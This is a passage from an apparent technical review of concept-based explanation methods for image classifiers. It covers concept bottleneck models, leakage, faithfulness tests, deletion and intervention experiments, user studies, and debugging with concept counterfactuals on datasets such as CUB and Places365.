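| 1/12 | 13.3% | 12.9% | 8.3% |
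| 1/4 | 33.4% | 31.8% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 53.9% | 50% |

The last column is the share of the image, and the maps do only slightly better than that. Even this small advantage may come from activity on the bird as a whole, since any region centred on the bird is more likely to contain its parts than a region of background is.

Aysel and colleagues warn that their maps may not capture a concept's true location, because the maps aren't part of PCBM's design. CUB also gives only the centres of body parts, not their outlines. Covering the part and measuring the PCBM score again, as in the audit, would avoid both problems. For now, the location results show that users can't find the evidence for a concept with these maps, and make it doubtful that the scores depend on the named parts.

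### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept models sometimes need leakage, the extra class information that most researchers treat as a defect to remove. If the available concepts are not enough to identify a species, a model without leakage can't be accurate, however well it recognises those concepts. He also argues that leakage can be harmless if the model keeps it separate from the concepts.

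His definition uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let Y be the species, X the image and C the true concepts. I(Y; X | C) is then what the image reveals about the species beyond the concepts. Suppose each concept's representation has a part that changes when a user corrects the concept and a residual part that doesn't, and let R be all the residual parts together. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

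- Sufficiency means that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), so the residual parts contain the species information that the concepts lack.
- Localization means that what a concept adds to the prediction of the species is in the part that a correction changes.

To encourage this kind of leakage, he adds a term to the training loss that penalises the model for predicting the wrong species after all of its concept scores are replaced with the true labels. He proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency if corrections already affect only the concept parts and the class layer is flexible enough. For localization, he offers only the hypothesis that neural networks tend to learn the simpler solution in which each concept has one place.

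He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. With the new term, a hybrid CBM, which had 500 unlabelled numbers in addition to its 22 concept scores, reached 73.3% accuracy. A CBM designed to prevent leakage reached 47.6%. Their concept scores were about equally good, with AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. He also compared the two models' five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, almost as many as between two training runs of the CBM designed to prevent leakage (4.45). Without the new term, the hybrid shared only 2.01 with that CBM.

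These results refute the claim that leakage necessarily makes a model inaccurate or ruins its concept scores. They are less convincing about explanations. The accuracies differ by 25.7 points, so the two models must disagree on at least a quarter of the birds, yet their lists of important concepts are nearly the same. The lists therefore omit much of what makes the hybrid's predictions different, which is possible because five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a CBM without leakage would predict less accurately without explaining more. This is reasonable if the explanation also includes how much the unlabelled numbers contributed.

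Whether CUB's full set of concepts is complete depends on whether the labels describe species or individual photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the 112 concepts as complete because every species has its own list, and removed 90 of them to create an incomplete task. Saralajew and colleagues consider the full set incomplete because the concepts that workers saw in individual photographs identify only 37.5% of the birds. They agree that leakage can be benign but want researchers to find its source before crediting the concepts with the accuracy.

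By his definition, extra species information in a standard CBM's scores can't be benign when the concepts are incomplete, because a correction replaces the whole score and leaves no residual part to hold the missing information. A CEM could qualify, because its vectors still contain information from the image after a user corrects a score. But localization here refers to a place in the model's representation, not in the photograph, so a CEM could meet both conditions even if its score for "red wing" came entirely from the bird's head.

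## Removing and changing concepts: does the output depend on them?

Blurring a bird's wing shows whether a score for "red wing" depends on the wing, but the species prediction may not depend on that score. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the concept and see whether the prediction changes. She can do this at several points between the photograph and the prediction.

| What the researcher changes | What a change in the output shows | What remains open |
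|---|---|---|
| The features, by moving them along a concept direction | The output depends on that direction | Whether the direction stands for the concept |
| The concept scores, by deleting or adding them in order of importance | The output depends on those scores, compared with a chosen "absent" value | Whether the scores are valid and the chosen value is realistic |
| One concept score, by correcting it by hand | The class layer uses the score | Whether the photograph would have produced the right score |
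| One attribute in the photograph | The output depends on the attribute | Which internal route the effect took, and whether the edit changed anything else |

### Necessity and sufficiency without an intervention

Some measures use the language of cause and effect although they change nothing. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, use only two values for each image. The value h is +1 if the network predicts the class and −1 if it doesn't, and c is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. They then define

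necessity = E[c | h = 1], sufficiency = E[h | c = 1].

If 90 of 100 images classified as zebras show stripes, the necessity of stripes is (90 − 10)/100, or 0.8. The definitions follow from three axioms: a concept's influence is a sum over images, splitting an image's probability between two identical copies does not change this sum, and an image adds more to it when its c and h agree better. Neither measure requires access to the network's internals, so both also work for other kinds of classifier.

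Feng and colleagues checked the measures on an ImageNet ResNet-18, using its 13 classes of cats, from Persian cats to cheetahs. When the network predicts "cheetah", the concept "cat family" should be necessary and "wolf" should not. When it predicts any kind of cat, the concept "cheetah" should be sufficient. The results matched these expectations.

Any reasonably accurate classifier would pass this test. If the network is usually right about cheetahs, most images it labels "cheetah" show a member of the cat family, whatever it used to recognise them. If 95% of these images also show dry grass, the necessity of dry grass is 0.90, whether or not the network relies on it.

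The same problem affects Feng and colleagues' comparison of two ResNet-18s fine-tuned on photographs with 64 human-labelled concepts, one with the training algorithm SGD and the other with AdamW. Among images classified as motorbikes, "leg" was more common for the AdamW network and "engine" less common. They conclude that AdamW gives too much importance to legs. But the AdamW network may have mistaken more people or horses for motorbikes, which would make "leg" more common even if legs had no effect on its predictions.

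They also prove that a version of TCAV that averages the sensitivities approximates their necessity measure, which would link the measure to the network's gradients. The proof assumes that the features and class weights have length 1, and that the network predicts the class only when their dot product is above 1 − ε²/8, where ε is the allowed error. For ε = 0.1, the features of every image assigned to the class must lie within about 3 degrees of the weight vector. ResNet-18's classes are unlikely to be that compact, so the theorem gives little reason to treat TCAV scores as measures of necessity.

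### Moving the features of a scene classifier

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) intervene on the features in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. One of their five networks is a Places365 ResNet-18 with 56.51% accuracy. They look for two directions per concept in its last feature grid. The decoding direction d detects the concept, so d · x is high if the features x at a grid position contain it. The concept moves the features along the encoding direction e. The distinction resembles that between classifier and pattern-based CAVs, but the method learns both directions without concept labels.

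Their method trains a set of detectors so that each grid position activates only a few of them. It estimates the encoding direction from the positions x where a detector is active:

e = cov(x, d · x) / var(d · x).

This calculation leaves out positions without the concept. A position that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so including positions without a car would make the "car" direction point partly away from "tree". Another part of the training shifts the features until every detector is exactly at its decision boundary, and rewards directions for which this shift makes the network's prediction very uncertain. This ties the concepts to information that the network uses. After training, Network Dissection names the concepts.

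With 512 pairs of directions, 407 detectors passed Network Dissection's threshold, and together they had 269 different names. Of these names, 165 are scenes, which limits what they can explain. If a network predicts "baseball field" because of a concept called "baseball stadium", a reader learns little about what in the image led to the prediction.

Doumanoglou and colleagues checked whether each pair of directions belongs together by repeatedly altering the pixels of photographs containing a concept to increase d · x. For about 90% of the encoding directions in the ResNet-18, the features moved in a direction within about 45 degrees of the encoding direction (a cosine above 0.7). Unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular, so this is good evidence that the two directions match. However, the altered images are dreamlike patterns, and adding a real skyscraper to a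 photograph might move the features differently.

The test of a concept's influence moves the features along e and records whether the probability of each class rises or falls. The influence score is 1 if the probability rises on every image, −1 if it falls on every image and 0 if the direction of change is inconsistent. A comparison with random directions determines which scores are significant. With 448 pairs, 304 encoding directions had a significant effect on at least one class. Of the 163,520 combinations of direction and class, 1,692 were significant, or about 1%.

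Some concepts appeared to have a positive influence on classes that they have nothing to do with. Doumanoglou and colleagues give three possible explanations:

- The network really is sensitive to the irrelevant concept, which is plausible for a classifier that is wrong on more than 40% of images.
- The effect is tiny, because the influence score counts only whether the probability rises or falls.
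- The label is misleading, because the detector doesn't recognise the named concept reliably.

A fourth possibility is that a class's probability rises even though its score falls, because a competing class's score falls more. Suppose "bedroom" and "hotel room" each have a probability of 50%, and a step along some direction lowers the bedroom score by 0.1 and the hotel room score by 0.5. The probability of "bedroom" rises to 60%, although the step provides evidence against both rooms. Reporting the changes in class scores as well would distinguish this case from real support for "bedroom".

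The directions can also be used to replace one object with another inside the features. In one photograph, the ResNet-18 predicted "driveway" with 69% confidence. Removing the road lowered this to 30.5%, and putting a building in its place changed the prediction to "apartment building" with 22% confidence. Removing the building from the original features left the confidence in "driveway" almost unchanged at 70.4%, but replacing it with an airplane changed the prediction to "runway" with 57% confidence. For this photograph, the driveway prediction therefore depends much more on the "road" direction than on the "building" direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that the new predictions match human intuition, but this is weaker evidence than a match with a known answer.

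An experiment with chess pieces tested this on a case with a known answer. A small network with five convolutional layers was trained on images in which half of the rooks had the word "rook" printed on them. On test images with the word, the network called every piece a rook and was right 34% of the time. One of the learned detectors found the word. Subtracting its encoding direction wherever the detector was active raised accuracy to 65%, while accuracy on images without the word fell only from 93% to 92%. Subtracting the decoding direction instead didn't help, and neither did nine of ten random directions. This is strong evidence that the encoding direction was the right one to change, although a printed word is much easier to isolate than a bed or a wing.

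### Deleting concepts in order of importance

A deletion test evaluates a whole ranking of concepts by importance. The researcher removes the concepts one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with no concepts and adds them in the same order, so the output should rise quickly.

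Researchers delete concepts in different ways. Kumar and Ahuja compare tests from several methods that discover concepts without labels. The ACE test paints the concept's pixels grey, while the MCD test fills the region with plausible new content. One test for CDISCO sets the network weights associated with the concept to zero. The CRAFT test sets the concept's score to zero, rebuilds the features from the remaining scores and runs the rest of the network on them. The ACE and MCD tests then measure accuracy, whereas the CRAFT test measures the class score.

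The choice of output can change which concept appears more important. In the made-up bottleneck for red birds, the cardinal scored 4.50 and the summer tanager 2.95. Red plumage contributed 3.00 to the cardinal's score and 2.85 to the tanager's, while the crest contributed 1.40 and −0.80. Plumage therefore contributed more than the crest to the cardinal's score, but the crest contributed more to the cardinal's lead over the tanager (2.20, compared with 0.15 for plumage).

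| Deleted concept | Cardinal score | Tanager score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 2.95 | Cardinal |
| Red plumage | 1.50 | 0.10 | Cardinal |
| Crest | 3.10 | 3.75 | Tanager |

Whether red plumage or the crest is more important depends on what the test measures. Deleting red plumage removes 3.00 points from the cardinal's score, more than deleting the crest does, but deleting the crest changes the prediction and so matters more for accuracy.

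Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests for two other reasons. It is unclear what value represents a deleted concept, since zero may not remove it completely and may also affect other concepts. The altered input or features may also be unlike anything the network was trained on, in which case its response is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

Deleting a concept requires choosing a value to replace its score, which is a problem for post-hoc CBMs because their scores often have no natural zero. Deletion can also produce inputs unlike those the network was trained on. This objection is serious for greyed-out pixels, which pass through the whole network. It is weaker for ResNet-18's pooled features, because only a linear layer follows and the effect of any change on the class scores is easy to calculate. However, the altered features may still not correspond to any possible photograph.

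Kumar and Ahuja mention one result that conflicts with a deletion test, though they did not measure how often such tests mislead. The paper that introduced HU-MCD, a successor to MCD, used a deletion test to claim that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD. On Kumar and Ahuja's measure, HU-MCD is more faithful only when both methods use few concepts.

### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), leaves the image and the features unchanged. It checks whether a reader could calculate the network's class scores from the explanation. If P_i(z) is the score of concept i for an image with pooled features z, and α_ki is its stated importance for class k, the reconstructed class score is

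ŷ_k = Σ_i α_ki P_i(z).

The measure has two parts. The first is the average absolute difference between the reconstructed and actual class scores. The second is the distance between the two sets of scores after they are converted to probabilities, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If the network assigns 90% and 10% to two classes and the reconstruction assigns 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.3, even though both favor the same class.

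Kumar and Ahuja wanted the calculation to be this simple because older measures used more powerful calculations. The ConceptSHAP measure trains a small neural network to rebuild the features from the concept scores, then passes the rebuilt features to the original last layer. The ICE measure also rebuilds the features, and it does not use the stated importances.

Kumar and Ahuja compared the measures on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, fine-tuned on 101 object categories. Their perfect explanation used the last layer's weight vectors as concepts and the vectors' lengths as importances. Randomizing the importances raised their probability distance from 0 to 0.862, and randomizing the concepts as well raised it to 0.883. Randomizing the importances did not change the ICE measure. One version of the ConceptSHAP measure matched the network's top class on 9.0% of images with the perfect explanation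 and 97.6% with the completely random one. A trained calculation can evidently extract class information from arbitrary directions, as with random concept banks in post-hoc CBMs.

They then tested seven methods on this network, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Same top class as the network | Probability distance | Rank correlation of class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.002 |
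| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |

Five of the seven methods nearly always identify the network's top class, but none reproduces its other outputs well. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network.

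The probability distance depends partly on the scale of the scores. Suppose the network gives one class a score of 10 and each of the other hundred a score of 0, so the top class has a probability of 99.5%. A reconstruction that halves every score lowers that probability to 59.7%, a distance of 0.40, even though every concept has the right relative importance. But halving the scores would not change their order, and the rank correlations are low too, so a common scaling error can't explain the poor results.

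Another reason, which Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge, is that most of these methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. Concepts found in photographs of cups may work badly on a photograph of a chair, but the measure still uses them to reconstruct the chair photograph's "cup" score. This is a harsh test for an explanation meant only to show what makes cups look like cups, but a fair one for an explanation of why the network chose "chair" over "cup", because that requires both scores.

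Kumar and Ahuja restrict the measure to the final layer, where a linear calculation is appropriate, and recommend assessing interpretability separately. This is necessary because their perfect explanation, the network's own class weights, reproduces every output but amounts to "this is a chair because it matches the network's chair direction". Swapping the names of two concepts would also leave the measure's result unchanged.

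FaCT, a method from 2025, avoids the need for a reconstruction by building concept contributions into the model. Kumar and Ahuja accept that such designs remove the need for a faithfulness check, but note that these models are often less accurate than ordinary ones. As with a CBM, the contributions also explain only the new model.

### Concepts as mediators

Mediation analysis, which comes from fields such as medicine and economics, studies how a cause has its effect. A drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure, which is then a mediator. With several mediators, the total effect is

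TE = DE + Σ_j IE_j + IE_μ.

DE is the direct effect that bypasses all mediators, IE_j is the effect through mediator j, and IE_μ covers interactions between mediators. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies this decomposition to concepts to prevent cases like the cardinal, where the explanation lists red plumage but the prediction depends on the crest.

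CCW-Net adds new layers to a frozen backbone. For CUB, the backbone is an Inception-v3 already trained on birds, and the new layers turn its features into one vector for each of 112 concepts. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, represents whether the concept is present, and its direction represents what the concept looks like in the image. A new class layer receives only these vectors, so the direct effect is zero, but the residual path in PCBM-h would count as a direct effect.

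Training adds penalties for breaking three rules:

- Necessity: replacing the vector of an absent concept with one that represents its presence should not change the output.
- Sufficiency: the separate effects of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output.
- Independence: the separate effects of all concepts should add up to their total effect.

Another optional penalty requires each present concept to account for at least an equal share of the total effect, such as a tenth if there are ten. This prevents a few concepts from accounting for the whole effect, but it also discourages the model from relying mainly on one distinctive feature, such as a crest.

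In CCW-Net, "necessity" means that absent concepts must have no effect. Feng and colleagues instead call a concept necessary if it is usually present when the network predicts the class. Neither definition covers the ordinary sense of necessity, that the prediction would fail without the concept, which Doumanoglou and colleagues tested when they removed the road from the driveway.

The necessity rule can also conflict with correct classification. Suppose a model has only the concepts "red" and "crest", each either fully present or absent. A tanager is red without a crest, and a cardinal is red with one. Adding a crest to the tanager's concepts gives exactly the cardinal's concepts, so the model should predict "cardinal", but the rule requires it to keep predicting "tanager". CCW-Net can avoid this conflict because its concept vectors have directions, so the "red" vector of a tanager can differ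 from that of a cardinal, but that difference would be leakage. The conflict is less common with CUB's concepts, since a concept for a plain head can distinguish the tanager from the cardinal.

Rountree and colleagues say they measure the effect of the concept vectors on their own model's output. They make no claim about the effect of the photograph's contents. As in post-hoc CBMs, the new layers learn from the correct species rather than from the original network's predictions.

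### Can an absent concept be evidence?

Rountree and colleagues want absent concepts to have no influence, but in the explanations of Doumanoglou and colleagues, absence can support a class. They calculate the contribution of a concept at one position in the image as

(w_k · e) × (amount of the concept in the image − amount in a baseline),

where w_k contains the network's weights for class k. The baseline is an artificial set of features for which the network is very uncertain. If a concept counts against the class and the image contains less of it than the baseline, both factors are negative and the contribution is positive.

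In one example, the ResNet-18 correctly classified a photograph as a baseball field. The class score was 19.7, and the concepts explained all but 0.28 of its difference from the baseline. The largest positive contributions came from "batter's box" and "baseball stadium", and from the absence of "train" and "forest road". The result for "train" is doubtful because its sign, unlike the sign for "forest road", depends on a correction for imperfect training.

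A classifier can legitimately use the absence of a concept as evidence for a class if that absence is more common in the class than in the others. If 99% of cardinals and 50% of other birds lack a streaked breast, seeing a breast without streaks roughly doubles the odds that the bird is a cardinal. Zhou and colleagues left negative evidence out of their decomposition because people find it harder to understand. That is a reason to present it carefully, but a network may still use it.

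Many weak absences can also add up. At most 28 of CUB's 112 concepts can be present in an image, so at least 84 are absent. If each absence independently multiplied the odds by only 1.05, 84 of them would multiply the odds by about 60. But the absences are not independent, because if the wing colour is red, the concepts for blue and yellow wings must be absent. An explanation that lists all three counts one observation three times.

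A large effect from absent concepts therefore does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. The effect is more worrying if the absence is irrelevant to the species, or if nobody could have observed it, as with the colour of a hidden leg. CUB's species labels also often mark a concept as absent when the crowd workers saw it in the photograph, so some of the influence attributed to "absent" concepts may come from visible ones.

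### Correcting a score by hand

A person can correct a concept score in a CBM and run the class layer again. If the made-up bottleneck mistakenly gives a tanager a crest score of 1.0, setting the score to 0 changes the prediction from cardinal to tanager, as in the deletion table. This shows that the class layer uses the score, which was already clear from its weights. It provides no evidence about how the model arrived at the wrong score, because the correction overrides that part of the model. The correction would work just as well if the score depended on the bird's beak.

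Accuracy after many corrections can be especially misleading on CUB. In the standard version, every species has its own list of concepts, so replacing all 112 scores with that list identifies the species to the class layer. High accuracy would then show that the class layer has learned which list belongs to which species. It would be more informative to correct one group of concepts, such as wing colour, and compare the result with a correction based on that photograph's own labels.

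For scores without a natural zero, such as PCBM's, the person also has to choose a value. For their own interventions, Doumanoglou and colleagues use either the average score among images with or without the concept, or a very high or low score from those images. An average is more typical, while an extreme value gives a clearer result but may produce less realistic features.

In a concept embedding model (CEM), a concept's vector still carries information from the image after someone corrects the concept's score, so two birds with identical corrected scores can receive different predictions.

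### Changing the photograph

Changing an attribute in the picture requires no concept vector or corrected score. If only the colour of a bird's wings changes, from red to yellow, any difference in the output comes from that colour. In the chess experiment, comparing the same pieces with and without the printed word showed that the network relied on the word before anyone looked for a concept direction.

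Bader and colleagues' SUB benchmark (2025) uses bird images that each have one attribute substituted. Such images can test concept validity and attribution faithfulness separately. If the wings are changed from red to yellow but the "red wing" score remains high, the score may depend on other features that indicate the bird's species. If the score changes correctly but the species prediction doesn't, the model recognises the new colour without relying on it for that prediction.

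A network that has never seen a cardinal with yellow wings may respond to how strange the bird looks. Kumar and Ahuja raise a similar objection to deletion. The edit may also alter the lighting or the shape of the wing. A useful control is a similar edit that leaves the named attribute unchanged, such as replacing the wing with a different red wing.

### One photograph, several attributions

The definitions can disagree even when every number is exact. Suppose a model calculates the cardinal's lead over the closest other species as

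lead = red + 3 × crest − 2 × streaks,

with concept scores from 0 to 1. For one photograph, red and crest are 1 and streaks are 0, so the lead is 4. Among all photographs classified as cardinals, 98% show red plumage, 80% a crest and none a streaked breast. The average scores over the whole dataset are 0.2 for red, 0.1 for crest and 0.5 for streaks. The model recognises crests partly by their colour, so repainting the bird brown also lowers the crest score to 0.5.

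| Measure | Red plumage | Crest | Streaked breast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity as defined by Feng and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| Change in lead per unit of concept score | +1 | +3 | −2 |
| Fall in lead when the score is set to 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Contribution compared with the average image | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Fall in lead when the picture changes | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |

In the last row, the researcher repaints the bird brown, removes the crest or adds streaks. Red plumage ranks first by necessity, but it contributes less than the absence of streaks when measured against the average image. Deletion gives streaks no importance because their score is already 0. Adding streaks lowers the lead by 2, so CCW-Net's necessity rule would penalise the model for them.

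Kumar and Ahuja's approach would evaluate the explanation as a whole. An explanation that lists only red plumage and the crest, with importances of 1 and 3, reproduces the lead of 4 exactly for this photograph. But for a red bird with streaks and no crest, it gives a lead of 1, while the model's lead is −1. The explanation has to include streaks to be faithful across the dataset, even though they are absent from this photograph.

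Setting the red plumage score to zero removes 25% of the lead, while repainting the bird removes 63%, because the colour also affects the crest score. Both figures are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes, so an attribution needs to be reported with the change it refers to.

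## People using the explanations: user studies and debugging

People use concept explanations for tasks such as predicting what a network will do or finding out why it fails. Testing whether an explanation helps with these tasks requires different experiments from testing whether it is faithful.

### Predicting the network's output

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The participants read explanations generated by the regression on human concept labels. The explanations described the same Places365 ResNet-18 whose explanations had changed with the probe dataset.

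A participant saw a photograph and 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked each concept as present or absent. The interface used these marks to calculate a score for each of four candidate scenes. The participant then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. A comparison group marked no concepts and instead saw, for each scene, ten example photographs that the network had assigned to that scene.

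| Explanation | Participants | Present concepts recognised | Accuracy | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 64.8% ± 23.9 | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 63.2% ± 26.9 | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% ± 24.9 | 63.6% ± 22.2 | 46.2 s |
| Example photographs | 25 | – | 60.0% ± 30.2 | 11.6 s |

If the large standard deviations describe differences between participants, the 4.8-point advantage of 8 concepts over example photographs has a standard error of about 7.7 points and could easily be due to chance. The 14.9-point fall in recognition from 8 to 32 concepts is better supported, with a standard error of about 6.6 points. However, recognition was measured as recall, so a participant who marked every concept as present would have scored 100%.

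The accuracies are also not quite comparable. In the example group, participants guessed the scene themselves. In the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues used the concepts each participant marked to calculate which scene scored highest, so accuracy there measures how well people spot concepts, not whether they understood the explanation. This accuracy hardly changes between 8 and 32 concepts even though recall falls, perhaps because a longer explanation depends less on any single concept.

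The study used only photographs for which the explanation, given the correct concept labels, picked the same scene as the network, so someone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. If the explanation picks the network's scene for only 80% of all photographs, that same person would be wrong 20% of the time in ordinary use. The restriction makes sense for studying how people cope with long explanations, but because of it the study can't test whether the explanations are faithful.

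The participants rated their experience with machine learning at 2.5 out of 5 on average, between having heard of it and knowing the basics. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect expertise to have little effect on how well people recognise concepts. That is plausible for beds and lamps, but a birdwatcher would probably find a nape or a wing bar more reliably than a layperson.

In a second task, participants chose their preferred explanation length after seeing how many of the network's predictions each length could reproduce. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32, although they admit that a developer might accept a longer explanation in return for more correct predictions. The limit is based on these preferences, since participants never had to recognise more than 32 concepts, and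 recall was already lower with 16 than with 8. A label-free CBM uses 25 to 35 concepts for each class, so a reader comparing two classes could face more than 32.

### Searching for the concept behind a mistake

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) describes a method meant for debugging. It starts from a misclassified photograph and looks for a combination of concept vectors that would correct the prediction with a small change to the photograph's features. If adding "stripes" turns a wrong prediction into "zebra", the explanation is that the network missed the stripes.

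They trained CAVs for 170 concepts on the pooled features of an ImageNet ResNet-18, using 100 pictures with each concept and 100 without it, and kept the 168 whose classifiers were at least 70% accurate on held-out pictures. For a photograph with features z and correct class y, the method minimises

CE(y, h(z + Σ_i w_i d_i v_i)) + α Σ_i |w_i| + β ‖w‖.

The function h is the network's last layer, v_i is the CAV of concept i scaled to length 1, and w_i is the amount of the concept to add or, if negative, remove. The factor d_i is the largest distance from the CAV's decision boundary among the pictures used to train the CAV, so w_i = 1 adds as much "snow" as the snowiest of them contained. CE is again the cross-entropy, and the α term keeps the list of concepts short.

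Limits on w_i keep the change realistic. The method can't add a concept that the CAV already detects in the photograph, remove one that is absent, or push a concept past the maximum. If d_i is 4 and the photograph lies at −1, on the "no snow" side, w_i can be at most (4 + 1)/4, or 1.25.

At the pooled features of ResNet-18, the explanation depends more on the last layer's weights than on the photograph. As with TCAV at this layer, adding a concept changes the class scores by the same amounts whatever the photograph contains. Two photographs of dogs with identical class probabilities therefore get identical explanations, unless the limits differ.

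To test the method on known faults, Abid and colleagues built 20 classifiers for five kinds of animal. They kept the ImageNet ResNet-18 frozen and trained a new last layer on 750 photographs, in which one animal always appeared with the same planted concept, an object or setting such as snow for dogs. They then used the method to explain 50 mistakes on photographs of that animal without the planted concept. On average, the method ranked the planted concept among its top three for 95% of the mistakes, compared with 2% for randomly chosen concepts. Testing each concept separately did nearly as well, at 91%.

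The individual scenarios are more revealing than the average.

| Animal and planted concept | Accuracy with the concept | Accuracy without it | Planted concept in top three | Same, for a network without the planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, snow | 76% | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| Dog, grass | 96% | 56% | 70% | 0% |
| Bird, water | 78% | 42% | 96% | 66% |
| Elephant, building | 82% | 72% | 100% | 0% |

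The explanation is clearly right for dogs and snow. The elephant classifier hardly depends on buildings, since its error rate rises only from 18% to 28% in photographs without them. If the two sets of photographs are otherwise equally difficult, about two-thirds of the mistakes would have happened even with a building present. The method still lists "building" for all of them. Adding a building would raise the elephant score, so the counterfactual may be true, but the missing building isn't the reason for most of these mistakes.

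For birds, the method listed water for 66% of the mistakes even without a planted fault. The control network may have picked up a natural association between birds and water, or the "water" vector may partly represent birds, and a user who sees "water" cannot tell which.

Abid and colleagues also tested the method when only some of the training photographs contained the planted concept. It still found the concept in most scenarios when at least about 20% of the photographs contained it. When they removed the planted concept from the list of available concepts, the method returned related ones. For dogs and beds, these included "sofa", "bedclothes" and "headboard", which would point a user towards the right concept. For dogs and snow, the top five were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight". Abid and colleagues regard such results as useful hints, but only "mountain" suggests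 snow, and the output doesn't show that the right concept is missing.

Abid and colleagues also applied the method to a ResNet-18 that sorts skin photographs into 114 conditions. For allergic contact dermatitis, the training set had 259 photographs of the lightest skin and 24 of dark skin. For 23 of 24 mistakes on dark skin, the method ranked "dark skin type" among the three concepts whose removal would most help correct the prediction. This fits the shortage of training images, and a dermatologist judged the explanations plausible. But the network was right on only 20% of all photographs, so mistakes on dark skin would be common even without a bias. Comparing the error rates for light and dark skin would show how much the bias adds. They left user studies for later work.

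### Removing concepts from a bottleneck

A PCBM makes a suspected fault easy to correct, because its last layer has one weight for each pair of concept and class. If a classifier relies on cats to recognise keyboards, the user can set the weight of "cat" for "keyboard" to zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested such edits in ten scenarios with five classes each. In each scenario, one class appeared with one concept in training and another in testing, such as tables that all came with dogs in training and with cats in testing. The main text gives the backbone as a ResNet-50, but the appendix gives it as a ResNet-18, so it is unclear which they used.

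They compared two edits. The first, pruning, sets the weight of the misleading concept to zero. The second also scales up the class's remaining positive weights until they add up to the original total. For example, if the keyboard weights are 0.6 for cat, 0.9 for keys and 0.3 for desk, removing cat reduces the total from 1.8 to 1.2, so the second edit multiplies the other two weights by 1.5, to 1.35 and 0.45. They also retrained the model on pictures from the test conditions as an upper reference point.

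| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Retrained on test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| PCBM-h | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Without any new images, pruning and rescaling achieve almost half the gain of retraining. PCBM-h gains less, probably because the edit leaves its residual path unchanged.

Most of PCBM's gain comes from the rescaling, however, and removing the concept adds only about 3 points. Larger weights tend to raise the class's score for any picture that shows its other concepts, including pictures of other classes. Most of the published accuracies are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 test pictures, so they probably cover only the affected class. If so, they would not reflect any new mistakes on the other four classes. Rescaling after removing a harmless concept would have been a useful control.

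The user experiment has a better control. Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers each edited PCBMs in nine scenarios, for a total of 270 edits. These models used CLIP's ResNet-50 rather than a ResNet-18, and took their concepts from text. Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which ones to remove. They did not know the planted correlation or the model's accuracy. The instructions suggested that it might make sense to remove concepts that seemed unrelated to the class.

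On average, they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

| Concepts removed by | PCBM | PCBM-h |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Random choice, same number | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Users | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Greedy search using test pictures | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Retraining on test conditions | 82.4% | 85.6% |

On the affected class, all 30 participants improved the PCBM-type models' accuracy on average, but only eight did so in every scenario. The gains varied widely. For keyboards that had always appeared with cats, PCBM's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 78.7%, while for televisions with fireplaces it rose only from 42.0% to 45.9%.

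Removing concepts at random lowered accuracy, so the choice of concepts matters. The edits also did little harm to the other classes. PCBM's average accuracy over all five classes rose from 80.3% to 82.2%, about what a 9.9-point gain on one class alone would produce.

This is evidence that the weights affect the PCBM's output roughly as their names suggest. The researchers also told participants which class to examine, help they would not have in practice. The participants repaired the bottleneck, but the classifier it was built from kept its original last layer.

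### How concept-based correction compares in 2026

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting ResNet-18 classifiers that rely on a misleading cue. Two use concept vectors. P-ClArC replaces each image's component along the cue's CAV with the average for images without the cue:

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · ā)v,

where a is the image's activations, v is the CAV with length 1 and ā is the average. RR-ClArC trains the network further with a penalty on its sensitivity to v. Deep feature reweighting and Group DRO don't use explanations. The former retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from every combination of class and cue, and the latter gives more weight to combinations on which the network does badly.

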